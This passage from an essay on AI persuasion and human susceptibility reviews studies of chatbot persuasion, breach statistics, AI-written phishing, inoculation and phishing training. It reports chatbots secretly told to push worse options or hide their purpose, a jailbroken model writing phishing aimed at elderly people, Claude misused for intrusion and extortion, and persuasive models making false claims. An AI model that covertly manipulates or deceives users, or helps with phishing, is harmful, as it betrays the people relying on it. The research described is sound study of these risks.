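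They also compared eight persuasion strategies. Giving the listener facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the instruction was only to be as persuasive as possible. Recasting the issue in moral terms did worse than that basic instruction. So the most successful approach was closer to a briefing than to a secret psychological trigger, although about 30% of the models' factual claims were inaccurate in the most persuasive conditions.

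*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) later compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. Compared with a chat about a non-political subject, AI moved opinions by about 13 points. Champion debaters, who had chosen the issues and prepared for them, moved opinions by 8.3 points, and ordinary members of the public by 4.7. No individual human persuader had an estimated effect larger than the AI's.

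Speed seems to explain the difference. The AI wrote almost 300 words per message with hardly any delay. When the researchers held it to the debaters' pace, about 50 words every minute and a half, it did no better than coached debaters. Its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the experiment, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they had heard was false.

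Hackenburg and colleagues could not tell why making more claims is more persuasive, and the possible reasons have opposite implications for whether minds are a monoculture. People may treat a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, which would be a weakness they share. Or minds may differ in which arguments persuade them, and a longer list is more likely to include one that works on a given listener.

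Some of this persuasion isn't manipulation, since changing someone's mind with accurate facts doesn't exploit anything. But people can't check claims as fast as a machine can produce them, and that is a weakness.

### Open and hidden attempts

People in these experiments had agreed to sit through a conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to everyday use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly gave 3,160 people one of three things for eight weeks: a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, an ordinary chatbot, or an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. The hidden campaign moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations and the single open conversation by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts are equivalent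 to 1 and 21 percentage points.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot make anyone debate politics. They seem right about how many people chatbot persuasion would reach, but their study is weaker evidence of how well people resist hidden persuasion once they encounter it. The chatbot argued only when the topic came up, which may have been rare for many people.

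Hidden persuasion can work well when the user has asked for advice on the decision. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted an AI about choices such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a quarrel with a friend. Some of the AI advisers had secret instructions to promote a worse option. Preferences for the worse options rose by up to 38 percentage points in the financial scenarios and 20 in the emotional ones, and at least three quarters of the people who received this advice called the adviser helpful. Someone shopping for a fitness tracker usually has no settled view to defend, and has also asked for the advice.

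Elsewhere, the difficulty of getting people to listen severely limits persuasion. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that only 1.7% of the voters one campaign targeted with AI text messages in the 2026 US midterms replied. If each voter who replied had moved by 13 points, the average shift across everyone targeted would have been about 0.2 points.

### How much it helps to know the target

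In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether information about a person makes a persuader more effective. In one version, they gave the model the participant's starting opinion and written reasons for it. In others, they trained models on data that also included personal details such as age, gender and party. Personalisation added an average of 0.43 points, and no more than 1 point in any version, while telling the model to use facts added about 2.3 points.

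If differences between minds worked like shuffled memory, this information should have increased persuasion far more than it did. Its small effect suggests that, at least on political issues, much the same arguments work on many different people. A fixed 200-word message moved opinion by about 7 points without responding to the reader.

Conversation makes the result less clear, because a model can learn about people from their replies. Conversations were between 41% and 52% more persuasive than the fixed message, and some of that advantage may come from answering a person's particular doubts, which is also a kind of personalisation. The experiment does show that a file of personal details adds little for an attacker who can already hold a conversation. This may not apply to fraud, where knowing which bank someone uses could make a false message much more believable.

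### How far people differ

An average shift of 13 points could mean that everyone moved 13 points, or that a fifth of people moved 65 and the rest didn't move. Comparing groups gives some idea of which is closer to the truth. In the 2026 experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than humans on all ten issues, and that its advantage was statistically significant in 45 of the 49 subgroups. The advantage was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue.

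The AI still failed to persuade many people. Of those who began by opposing the position it argued for, 48% ended up supporting it, far more than the 24% to 34% that human persuaders won over.

The method also works in different countries. Smithsonian Magazine describes experiments in which voters spent about six minutes with a chatbot that backed one candidate. Trump supporters moved almost 4 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, while Harris supporters moved just over 2 points towards Trump. The effects were larger in Canada and Poland. According to PsyPost, the effects shrank by more than half when the researchers stopped the chatbot from using facts.

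Political loyalties offer some protection. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic misconception with ChatGPT. A short warning that the model was biased against their party made ChatGPT 28% less persuasive. The warning also made people less willing to accept a correction, so suspicion that protects people from an attack can also lead them to reject accurate information.

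A method that changes someone's opinions may not change their behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's effects on the two can be unrelated, and that conversations full of facts were less effective at producing political action. The right kind of facts can still increase donations. In the debater study's final experiment, participants could give away part of a £1 bonus. An AI that explained what a donation would achieve raised giving by 21 pence, while professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

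A fast conversation packed with relevant claims comes closest to a universal exploit, because it shifts average opinion across many issues and kinds of people. But its effect is partial and mostly wears off, whereas a software exploit usually works outright on every copy with the flaw, and the attacker keeps control until somebody removes their access. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

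Persuasion also seems less likely than a computer worm to spread from one victim to the next. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found that models could both raise and lower belief in conspiracy theories, but raising it had little effect on the practice social media posts participants then wrote.

### The assistants people share

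A second monoculture may be forming in the chatbots people use. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, and a handful of companies make the most popular ones. People who rely on the same chatbot get advice from the same model, with the same mistakes and leanings, even if they have little else in common.

A company can also change that model for all of them at once, so bad changes spread as easily as patches. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues compared two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that differed only in their later training. The newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive, but its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 percentage points lower.

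Small effects matter more when they all push opinion in the same direction. A hidden campaign that moves opinion by 1 percentage point is hardly worth running against one person, but across an assistant's 10 million users it would change about 100,000 people's answers. The effects of many assistants with independent leanings would partly cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the companies behind the most persuasive systems could gain power even if every campaign had equal access to those systems, because the companies decide which positions their models can be used to argue for.

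Today's assistants are not identical. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models from four companies on 19,145 people and found that Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. But the assistants may be less diverse than the number of brands suggests. The benefit of using two designs in the 1,000-system example depends on their flaws being independent, and models trained on similar text by similar methods may well have similar flaws.

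This monoculture is at least easier to break up than one in human nature would be. A government could apply Geer and colleagues' cap by not letting any one assistant advise more than half of its officials, although it would have to pay to check and maintain several. The bank could make a smaller change at little cost by ensuring that its two approvers don't ask the same assistant whether a payment request looks genuine.

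## Why attackers turned from machines to people

A thief who wants a bank's money could look for a flaw in the payment software instead of fooling either approver. Security specialists often use *displacement* to explain why so many attackers prefer to fool people. In this account, attackers moved to people as the easiest remaining route when technical defences improved. Schneier's line from 2000 about professionals targeting people is an early version of this idea.

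The claim is that attackers take the easiest route, and that better technical defences have made people the easiest route. The general rule is better supported than the historical claim.

### The cost of each success

An attacker can compare routes by dividing the cost of an attempt by its chance of success, which gives the average cost of one success. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a software exploit costs $100,000 and has a 50% chance of getting into a company. Each success then costs $200,000 on average. A phone call to an employee, including research beforehand, costs $500 and works 2% of the time, so each success costs $25,000. The calls are the better choice for the attacker, even though 98 out of 100 will fail.

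Whether AI leads attackers back to machines depends on how much it lowers the cost of exploits relative to the cost of phone calls. If AI makes only the exploit ten times cheaper, attacking software will cost $20,000 per success, and attackers may switch back. But AI can also make phone calls, and if it cut their cost tenfold too, deception would cost $2,500 per success and remain the better choice.

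The simple rule leaves out reuse. An attacker who tries the same $100,000 exploit on 100 companies and gets into half of them spends $2,000 per success, plus the small cost of each attempt. The caller has to start again with every employee. The rule also treats all successes as equally valuable, but a spy agency may pay far more to get into one particular ministry unnoticed. In Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2025), attackers got in through exploits in 70% of breaches motivated by espionage.

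Rather than choose between attacking machines and attacking people, many criminals buy access from someone who has already broken in. According to Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), sellers typically ask about $700 for an ordinary user's account on a company's network and $1,300 for an administrator's. The report describes these prices as lower than expected.

### How attackers get in

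*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) cites researchers who claim that 70% to 80% of cyberattacks involve social engineering. Annual figures from Verizon, an American telecoms company, seem at first to support a similar claim. In its 2026 report, Verizon found a "human element" in 62% of more than 22,000 breaches, meaning confirmed cases of someone obtaining data without permission.

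But Verizon's human element includes much more than deception. DomainTools (2025), a security company that contributes data to the report, breaks down the 2025 edition's total of 60%. Attackers used stolen passwords or other credentials in 32% of breaches and deceived someone in 23%. Honest mistakes, such as sending a file to the wrong person, played a part in 14%, and people opened or downloaded malicious software in 7%. The categories overlap because an attacker can steal a password with a phishing email and use it later. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2024) also changed the definition to exclude malicious insiders, which lowered that year's figure from 76% to 68%.

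How attackers first got in is a better test of displacement. In the 2026 edition, they got in by exploiting a software vulnerability in 31% of breaches, up from 20% a year earlier. They used stolen credentials in 13%, phishing in 16%, and pretexting, which means telling an invented story in a live exchange, often by phone, in another 6%. Phishing and pretexting together made deception the first step in about 22% of breaches, well behind software exploits.

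Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, gets a similar result from its own investigations. Its *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports how attackers got in, as a share of the cases where investigators could tell, but does not calculate an overall human element. Exploits were the most common method for the sixth year running, at 32%. Voice phishing (phishing by telephone) came second at 11%, and email phishing had fallen from 22% in 2022 to 6%.

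Verizon's breach reports show attackers moving towards machines, contrary to the usual history in which they turned from machines to people. The share of breaches that began with an exploit rose by 180% in the 2024 edition, largely because criminals exploited one flaw in MOVEit, a widely used file-transfer program. It rose by another 34% in the 2025 edition, and Verizon linked this growth to a slow decline since 2022 in the share of breaches involving a human element.

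The cost rule can explain why. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026) reports that Verizon's researchers blame the latest rise more on patching backlogs than on AI. In 2025, organisations fully fixed only 26% of their flaws listed in the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, down from 38% the year before. The typical organisation had 16 such flaws to fix, up from 11. An attacker who finds one still open can often use an exploit someone else has already written.

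The trend may be less dramatic than it looks. For the 2026 edition, Verizon collected more data in bulk from large extortion and espionage campaigns, which may have raised the share of exploits. Investigators also can't always tell how an attacker got a password, so some cases they classify as stolen credentials probably began with a phishing email nobody noticed. Finally, deception's share may have fallen because exploits grew faster, not because deception became rarer.

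More recent data point the other way. Cisco Talos' *IR Trends Q1 2026* (2026) found that phishing was again the most common way attackers got in, accounting for over a third of the cases where investigators could identify the method. The data cover one company's cases over three months, and phishing had last ranked first in the second quarter of 2025.

### Where displacement does happen

Displacement is easier to see when a single defence improves. Many companies now require a second proof of identity at login, such as a code from the employee's phone, so a stolen password is no longer enough. Mandiant describes a criminal group that got around this by phoning help desks, posing as employees, and asking staff to reset those employees' passwords and change the settings for the second proof.

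Email shows a similar pattern. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), an article introducing Mandiant's findings, reports that email phishing declined as automated defences improved and that attackers turned to live voice calls. This shift was from one way of deceiving people to another. Voice and email phishing together made up 17% of Mandiant's cases in 2025, a smaller share than email phishing alone in 2022, although Mandiant has since refined its categories.

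Verizon describes a trick that avoids most technical defences. The attacker signs an employee up for so many mailing lists that their inbox fills with suspicious messages. Someone claiming to be from the help desk then contacts the employee on Microsoft Teams, a workplace chat program, and offers to fix the problem if the employee shares control of their computer. The attacker needs no malicious code, because the remote-control tool is usually part of the operating system and the company has approved it.

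The easiest way in also depends on the target. SecurityWeek reports that in Mandiant's investigations of cloud services, where a company's data sits on another firm's computers, voice phishing was the most common way in, at 23%, while exploits accounted for 6%. This is probably because cloud providers patch much of the software themselves, so their customers leave fewer old flaws open. If so, this fits the displacement claim, but only for the parts of computing where patching works well.

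### What fraud figures measure

People appear to be a much bigger target than machines in the FBI's figures. Victims reported $20.877 billion in internet crime losses to the bureau in 2025, up 26% in a year, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). "Cyber-enabled fraud" made up $17.7 billion of this, or 85%.

The FBI counts complaints, not break-ins, so the figure doesn't mean that 85% of break-ins involve deception. According to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*, the FBI defines cyber-enabled fraud as fraud in which criminals use the internet or other technology, which doesn't require breaking into a computer. The total includes people who sent their savings to fake investment advisers, and those scammers had no software exploit they could have used instead. The figures show that deceiving people pays very well, but they give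 little evidence of whether better computer security pushed criminals into it.

Complaints and losses can also move in opposite directions. Heiding and colleagues cite FBI figures showing that phishing complaints rose from about 115,000 in 2019 to 300,000 in 2023. In 2025, complaints of phishing or spoofing numbered 191,561, yet total losses reached a record. Criminals may be earning more from fewer, more elaborate deceptions, or people may no longer bother to report ordinary phishing emails.

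The 2025 figures were the first to count AI-related complaints separately. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) reports 22,364 of them, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of total losses. The average loss was about $40,000, almost the same as the $39,000 for cyber-enabled fraud in general. So there is no sign yet that AI increases the average loss, though many victims can't tell whether the scammer used AI.

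### Experiments on AI-written phishing

AI can make each successful deception cheaper by lowering the cost of an attempt or by making it more likely to work. Early models wrote phishing emails that worked better than ordinary ones but not as well as those written by skilled people. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), between 30% and 44% of recipients clicked a link in emails written by GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, compared with 19% to 28% for an ordinary phishing email and 69% to 79% for emails that people wrote using a set of expert rules.

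By the following year, AI had caught up with human experts. Heiding and colleagues recruited 101 people around universities, told them they would receive targeted marketing emails, and randomly assigned them to four groups. One group got an ordinary phishing email, and 12% clicked. Another got emails written by human experts, and 54% clicked. A third got emails from an automated system that searched the web for each person, profiled their work and interests, and used the profile to write a message, and 54% clicked. The fourth got emails from the same system, but a person could step in to improve its work, and 56% clicked.

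Real attackers probably can't expect a click rate near 54%. The study had only about 25 people in each group, so the true rates could easily be 20 percentage points higher or lower. The participants also expected emails from the study, and clicking a link is not the same as handing over a password. Companies that send fake phishing emails to their own staff see far fewer clicks, with a median rate of 1.4% in Verizon's 2026 data. The median for simulated attacks by phone or text message was about 2%, though from only 35 campaigns.

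The experts wrote one email, an invitation to a research project, which they could send to all 25 people because everyone in the group was connected with a university. The AI wrote a different message for each person and did no better. Its advantage is that it can cheaply do the same for thousands of people who have little in common. Heiding and colleagues calculate that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable for large audiences, once the attacker has recovered the cost of building the system.

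AI companies train their models to refuse such work, but attackers can often get around this. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims* (2025) tested AI-written phishing emails on 108 volunteers from two organisations for older people in California, sending each of them one to three messages. Meta's AI wrote one of the emails without objection, even though the request stated its malicious purpose. Some recipients clicked the link in that email.

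Criminals have adopted AI tools, but the effect on break-ins is still hard to see. DomainTools reports that the share of malicious emails containing AI-generated text rose from about 5% to 10% in two years. But Mandiant concludes that breaches in 2025 were not the direct result of AI, and that most still came from ordinary human and organisational failures.

AI is making software attacks cheaper too, as the rapid discovery of new flaws suggests. According to Schneier on Security, one criminal used Anthropic's Claude against both machines and people. Claude broke into networks and collected passwords, then worked out how much money to demand and wrote the extortion emails. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) notes that AI-assisted work on software flaws has grown since October 2025, when its latest data end. It is too early to say whether AI will lower the cost of exploits faster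 than the cost of deception.

### Deceived actions and changed convictions

All these statistics and experiments measure what people did, such as clicking a link, resetting a password or sending money. They show that attackers can get into computer systems and bank accounts through people, but not that people's convictions are easy to change.

An impostor can get a help-desk worker to reset a password without changing the worker's mind about anything important. The worker already believes they should help colleagues who are locked out, so the attacker only has to deceive them about who is calling.

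A success rate that is high enough for a thief may be too low for someone trying to change opinions. If a caller has a 2% chance of fooling each employee, and the results are independent, calling 100 employees gives an 87% chance of fooling at least one. Fooling one may be enough to get into the company. A political campaigner with the same success rate would win over about two people out of 100, which would matter only in a very close election.

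Investment scams, which led to 72,984 complaints to the FBI in 2025, come closer to changing what people believe. A victim may trust a fake adviser for months and keep sending money. But most victims had no earlier opinion of the adviser, and the complaints don't show how many people the scammers failed to persuade. The scams are better evidence that people can form a false belief about something new to them than that they will abandon long-held political or moral views.

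The displacement argument doesn't apply to attempts to change people's convictions either. A thief can get the same money by attacking a server or by deceiving the person who runs it. But nobody can change a voter's values by exploiting a flaw in a server, so better software security gives attackers no particular reason to turn to political persuasion. Cheaper persuasion might give them one, and AI has already made a persuasive conversation much cheaper than an hour of a skilled debater's time.

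## Whether teaching can serve as a patch

If a machine can hold a persuasive conversation for almost nothing, one response is to make people harder to persuade. Teachers, fact-checkers and regulators have tried preparing people for a falsehood before they meet it, teaching them habits for judging any information, correcting falsehoods afterwards, and labelling where a message came from. These methods are the closest thing people have to software patches. A patch is complete, testable, easy to copy and lasting, and each method falls short in at least one of these respects.

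### Preparing people in advance

*Inoculation* means exposing people to a weakened or explained manipulation so that they resist the real one later. The psychologist William McGuire developed the theory in 1961 by analogy with vaccination, as *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) recounts. He thought a weakened argument would prompt people to prepare replies, much as a weakened germ prompts the body to make antibodies. A typical treatment first warns people that someone may try to mislead them, which should motivate them to resist. It then shows them a weak version of the trick and explains what is wrong with it.

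Some treatments address a single false claim, while others address a technique used in many claims. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, calls these issue-based and technique-based, respectively. Issue-based treatments are closer to ordinary patches, but their makers have to know in advance which false claim people will encounter.

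*Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues, 2022) reports the best-known tests of technique-based inoculation. It used five 90-second videos about emotionally manipulative language, incoherent arguments, false choices, scapegoating and personal attacks. In six randomised trials with 6,464 people, participants watched one of these or a neutral video, then rated ten invented social media posts, some of which used the technique. Those who saw the relevant video were better at recognising the technique, by 0.28 to 0.68 standard deviations. (At 0.5, the average trained person does better than about 69% of untrained people.) The effect on which posts they said they would share was smaller, at 0.10 to 0.34 standard deviations.

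The researchers then ran two of the videos as YouTube advertisements, which about 967,000 people watched. Within a day, some viewers got a one-question quiz about a manipulative headline, and so did similar users who had not seen the advert. Viewers did better, but the difference was only about the size of a rise from 50% to 54.5% correct. If that difference held for everyone who watched, the campaign helped roughly 40,000 more people name the trick, at least for a day.

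Videos are easy to copy, but it is harder to get people to watch them. Advertising gets around this by showing them to people who didn't ask. *Inoculation hesitancy* reports that more people were willing to watch an inoculation video from Harvard than one from Meta, so a video's reach may depend on who offers it. Shortening the videos can also make them less effective. In *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations*, 50-second videos helped people tell manipulative posts from ordinary ones, while 20-second versions mostly did not.

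### How quickly the lesson fades

*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments with 11,759 people on how long inoculation lasts. In one, participants read a misleading petition suggesting that scientists disagree about whether humans are warming the climate. People who had no preparation lowered their estimate of scientific agreement from 84% to 80%. People who had first read an inoculation message raised theirs from 85% to 92%, so the message probably taught them about the consensus as well as protecting them.

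The gap between the two groups was 0.74 standard deviations immediately, 0.38 after eight days and 0.28 after 29. Even if someone reread the message every month and each reading restored its full effect, their average protection between readings would be only slightly over half of the initial level.

The effect of the game *Bad News* faded faster. Players learn the tricks of misinformation by creating and spreading it on a simulated social network. The effect fell from 0.78 to 0.24 within nine days and was no longer statistically significant. A video about emotional language had a smaller initial effect, about 0.30, but it was still 0.23 after 29 days. Results for video differed between experiments, however.

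Memory of the training best explained who stayed protected. A second video that repeated the content restored the original effect, while a reminder that misinformation is dangerous added little. Tests may also work as reminders. *Inoculating against the spread of Islamophobic and radical-Islamist disinformation* describes earlier work in which the benefit of a 15-minute game wore off after two months, but lasted three months when researchers kept testing the players. Maertens and colleagues warn against taking the vaccine analogy literally, because psychological inoculation protects less than a vaccine and wears off sooner.

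### Better judgement or more suspicion

A lesson can help people reject falsehoods without improving their judgement, because someone who distrusts everything will reject more falsehoods too. Signal detection theory, which grew out of the analysis of radar, separates these effects. It assumes that each item seems more or less false to the reader, who rejects any that pass a personal threshold. False items seem falser on average, but the two groups overlap. *Discrimination*, written d′, is the distance between their averages in standard deviations. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width,

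d′ = z(share of false items rejected) − z(share of true items rejected)

where z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve.

Suppose people reject 60% of false items and 20% of true ones before a lesson, and 70% and 30% afterwards. They are readier to reject things but no better at telling true from false, since d′ has gone from about 1.09 to 1.05. The lesson would look like a success if we measured only the false items. If 50 of every 1,000 items people read are false, they will now reject 5 more falsehoods and 95 more truths.

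Many researchers check for this by subtracting one score from the other, but Higham shows that such differences can mislead. Someone who rejects 20% of false items and 3% of true ones has a gap of 17 points. If they become more suspicious, with d′ still at 1.09, they might reject 60% of false items and 20% of true ones, which widens the gap to 40 points although their judgement hasn't improved.

*Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) uses signal detection to reanalyse five studies of *Bad News* and a similar game, *Go Viral!*. When the true and false items were comparable, players rated all news as more false and were no better at telling true from false. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* reports a similar pattern in a separate experiment, and *Re-examining the bad news game* finds that Indian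 players did not improve at telling true news from false.

Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, which covers 33 experiments with 37,025 people. Both games and videos helped people tell misinformation from reliable information, without making them more suspicious in general. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, calls this a direct rebuttal of the earlier reanalysis.

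The larger analysis is probably the better guide to inoculation's average effect, though two of its authors helped create the YouTube videos. The case for *Bad News* looks weaker. Some of the disagreement may also arise because the studies asked people to make different distinctions. In the video trials, people compared posts that used a manipulative technique, which were not always false, with posts that didn't use it. A viewer who learns to spot emotional language will do well on that test but may also dismiss a true and urgent warning.

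Extra suspicion is a bigger problem if people already doubt too much. The John Templeton Foundation's *Gullibility's Mirror Image* describes work by Gawronski, Nahon and Ng, who found that people are quite good at telling true from false information, and that bias more often makes them doubt truths than believe falsehoods. More suspicion of payment requests may still be worthwhile, since checking a genuine one takes only a phone call. But a reader who wrongly rejects a true report about a vaccine may never check it.

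### General lessons in checking

Media-literacy lessons teach habits meant to work on any message, such as checking the source. They are easy to copy, but short ones have modest effects. In a study cited by Roozenbeek and colleagues, a brief list of tips improved people's detection of false headlines by 0.20 standard deviations.

*Think First, Verify Always* (Aydin, 2025) tested a lesson about AI on 151 Americans. Half had a three-minute lesson on thinking for themselves before consulting an AI and checking important claims independently. The others had a lesson of the same length on passwords, backups and software updates. On an 18-question test immediately afterwards, the first group scored 65.3% and the second 57.4%.

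That is a good result for a three-minute lesson, but the test partly measured whether people had learned the lesson's principles. The largest gain was on ethical questions, where the average score rose from 36% to 52%. The average score on awareness, which included spotting signs of AI-written phishing, rose from 57.8% to 62.0%, but this increase was not statistically significant. Nobody retested the participants later, so the trial doesn't show whether the gains lasted.

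### Correcting a belief afterwards

Corrections have an advantage because the falsehood is already known. Their main weakness is the "continued influence effect", in which a false claim keeps affecting people's thinking after they have seen it refuted. *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour* adds that fact checks on social media often miss the people most vulnerable to misinformation.

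Researchers disagree about how well corrections work on average. Chan and Albarracín pooled 75 studies of science misinformation and found an effect of 0.11 standard deviations, which they could not distinguish from zero. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, reanalysed the evidence and rejected that conclusion. *Reply to Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025) defends the decision to combine two kinds of comparison: whether people who see a correction believe the claim less than people who don't, and whether they still believe it more than people who never met the falsehood. A correction can easily reduce belief without bringing it down to the level of people who never met the falsehood, so combining the comparisons may hide a real benefit.

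A written fact check also cannot answer a reader's own reasons for believing something. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) tested an approach that could. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, then rated their belief from 0 to 100. Some had a three-round conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, which was instructed to rebut that evidence. The others talked to it about something unrelated. The rebuttal conversations took about eight minutes and reduced belief by about 20% on average. The effect showed no significant sign of fading ten days or two months later.

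In 2026 *Science* attached an expression of concern to the paper. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error added stray rows to the public data. Costello and colleagues posted corrected data in September. The main analyses now cover 2,044 people instead of 2,190, but the reduction is still about 20% and present after two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch, in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments.

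The method can also work within days of an event. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) describes experiments in the days after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in 2024 and the killing of Charlie Kirk in 2025. Conversations with a model reduced people's conspiracy beliefs more than an unrelated chat or a fact sheet did. It was less clear whether the conversations made people less likely to believe other conspiracy theories one to two months later.

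These conversations are much easier to copy than a skilled human debunker, but attackers can copy them too. In their 2026 experiments, Costello and colleagues recruited people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. A version of GPT-4o without its safeguards lowered belief by 12.1 points when arguing against the theory and raised it by 13.6 when arguing for it. The standard version did about as well in both directions. Participants rated the model's arguments more highly when it promoted the theory.

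The researchers then told the misled participants what had happened and had the model rebut its own false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its original level. That is encouraging, but outside an experiment nobody knows exactly who has been misled or what they were told.

Instructing the model to use only accurate arguments prevented much of the harm. It then raised conspiracy belief by only 4.6 points and could still lower belief almost as well. A company could give the same instruction to every user's assistant, but an attacker running their own model would leave it out.

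### Labels and warnings

Since 2 August 2026, European Union law has required providers to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI. AI labels are easy to copy and test, but they seem to do almost nothing against persuasion. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about public policies. The messages moved opinion by an average of 9.74 percentage points, and the effect did not differ significantly between messages labeled as written by an AI, labeled as written by a human expert, or left unlabeled.

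In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested labels in live conversations with 1,500 British adults. The chatbot moved opinion by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent AI label. Nearly everyone remembered the label, but it added no new information because at least 98% of people in every group already knew they were talking to an AI.

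A third group saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for and an order to hide its purpose. The shift fell to 6.3 points. This large reduction depends on the persuader being honest about its aims. Participants who saw the instructions also thought worse of the campaign's methods and supported stronger penalties against it, which gives campaigners a reason not to disclose the instructions.

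A general warning doesn't need the persuader's cooperation. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two trials with 3,208 Americans, who discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1 or another political question with Grok 4.5. Some first read a short notice that people can prompt language models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present information selectively. The notice reduced the change in attitudes by about 48%. Telling people which side the model would argue for added no significant protection.

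The warning halved the shift in attitudes, but the shift was small to begin with, so the reduction averaged about 2 points out of 100. The trials measured attitudes immediately after the conversation, so they can't show whether the warning would help someone a week later.

The warning did not significantly reduce trust in AI in general. But this doesn't settle whether it helped people tell good arguments from bad ones, because the political questions had reasonable arguments on both sides and the trials did not compare responses to good and bad arguments. Like the bias warning in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, the warning might also make people resist accurate corrections, such as those from a chatbot trying to talk them out of a conspiracy theory.

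### A slow patch or no patch

The best reason to think of learning as a slow, partial patch is that people build up some defences over time, as they did against advertising. But Maynard asks whether AI offers any cues to learn from, since a language model writes invented claims as fluently as true ones. A friendly manner may also weaken doubts people already have. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes a study in which people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was badly wrong.

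The existing lessons also leave out much of what makes AI persuasive. Roozenbeek and colleagues' videos teach people to notice scapegoating and emotional language, but the most persuasive chatbots rely on large numbers of factual claims. No one would want to patch people's willingness to change their minds when given evidence, which has allowed chatbots to talk people both out of conspiracy theories and into them.

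None of these methods is a patch in the strict sense, because none removes the vulnerability. Corrections are more like cleaning an infected machine, which can still catch the next infection. The term "partial patch" fits best when people learn a specific fact or give up a specific false belief, since that change can last for months. General resistance needs regular reminders, and a single lesson will probably have little remaining effect by the end of the year.

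The most promising results against chatbots came from notices that people read just before a conversation. If the notice appears every time, nobody has to remember it, although people may eventually stop paying attention to it. The notice is also more a change to the screen than to the person, so engineers can test, copy and update it.

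## What phishing training and simulated attacks have shown

Phishing training has been tested under more realistic conditions than games, videos and warnings, where most people knew they were taking part in research. Companies send fake attacks to their own staff on ordinary working days, and software records who falls for them. The results are also better measured than those of any other attempt to teach people to resist deception, because a click on a fake email is always a mistake and researchers have followed tens of thousands of employees for months.

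The usual method is *embedded training*. A company writes an email that imitates a real attack, such as a notice about a new vacation policy with a link to the details. The story that tempts people to click is called the *lure*. Employees usually know that the company runs such tests but not when, which raises ethical questions. Someone who ignores the email sees nothing more. Someone who clicks lands on a web page explaining that the email was a test, what the warning signs were, and how to spot them next time. The theory is that people learn best right after making a mistake. Some weeks later, the company sends another fake email.

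### The trial at UC San Diego Health

Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed an eight-month trial at UC San Diego Health. The organisation randomly divided 19,789 employees into five groups and sent each employee one of ten simulated phishing emails every month. In four groups, anyone who clicked got a lesson, either a page of tips or an interactive exercise with questions. Each kind of lesson came in a general version and a version based on the email the person had just clicked. People in the control group who clicked saw only an error page.

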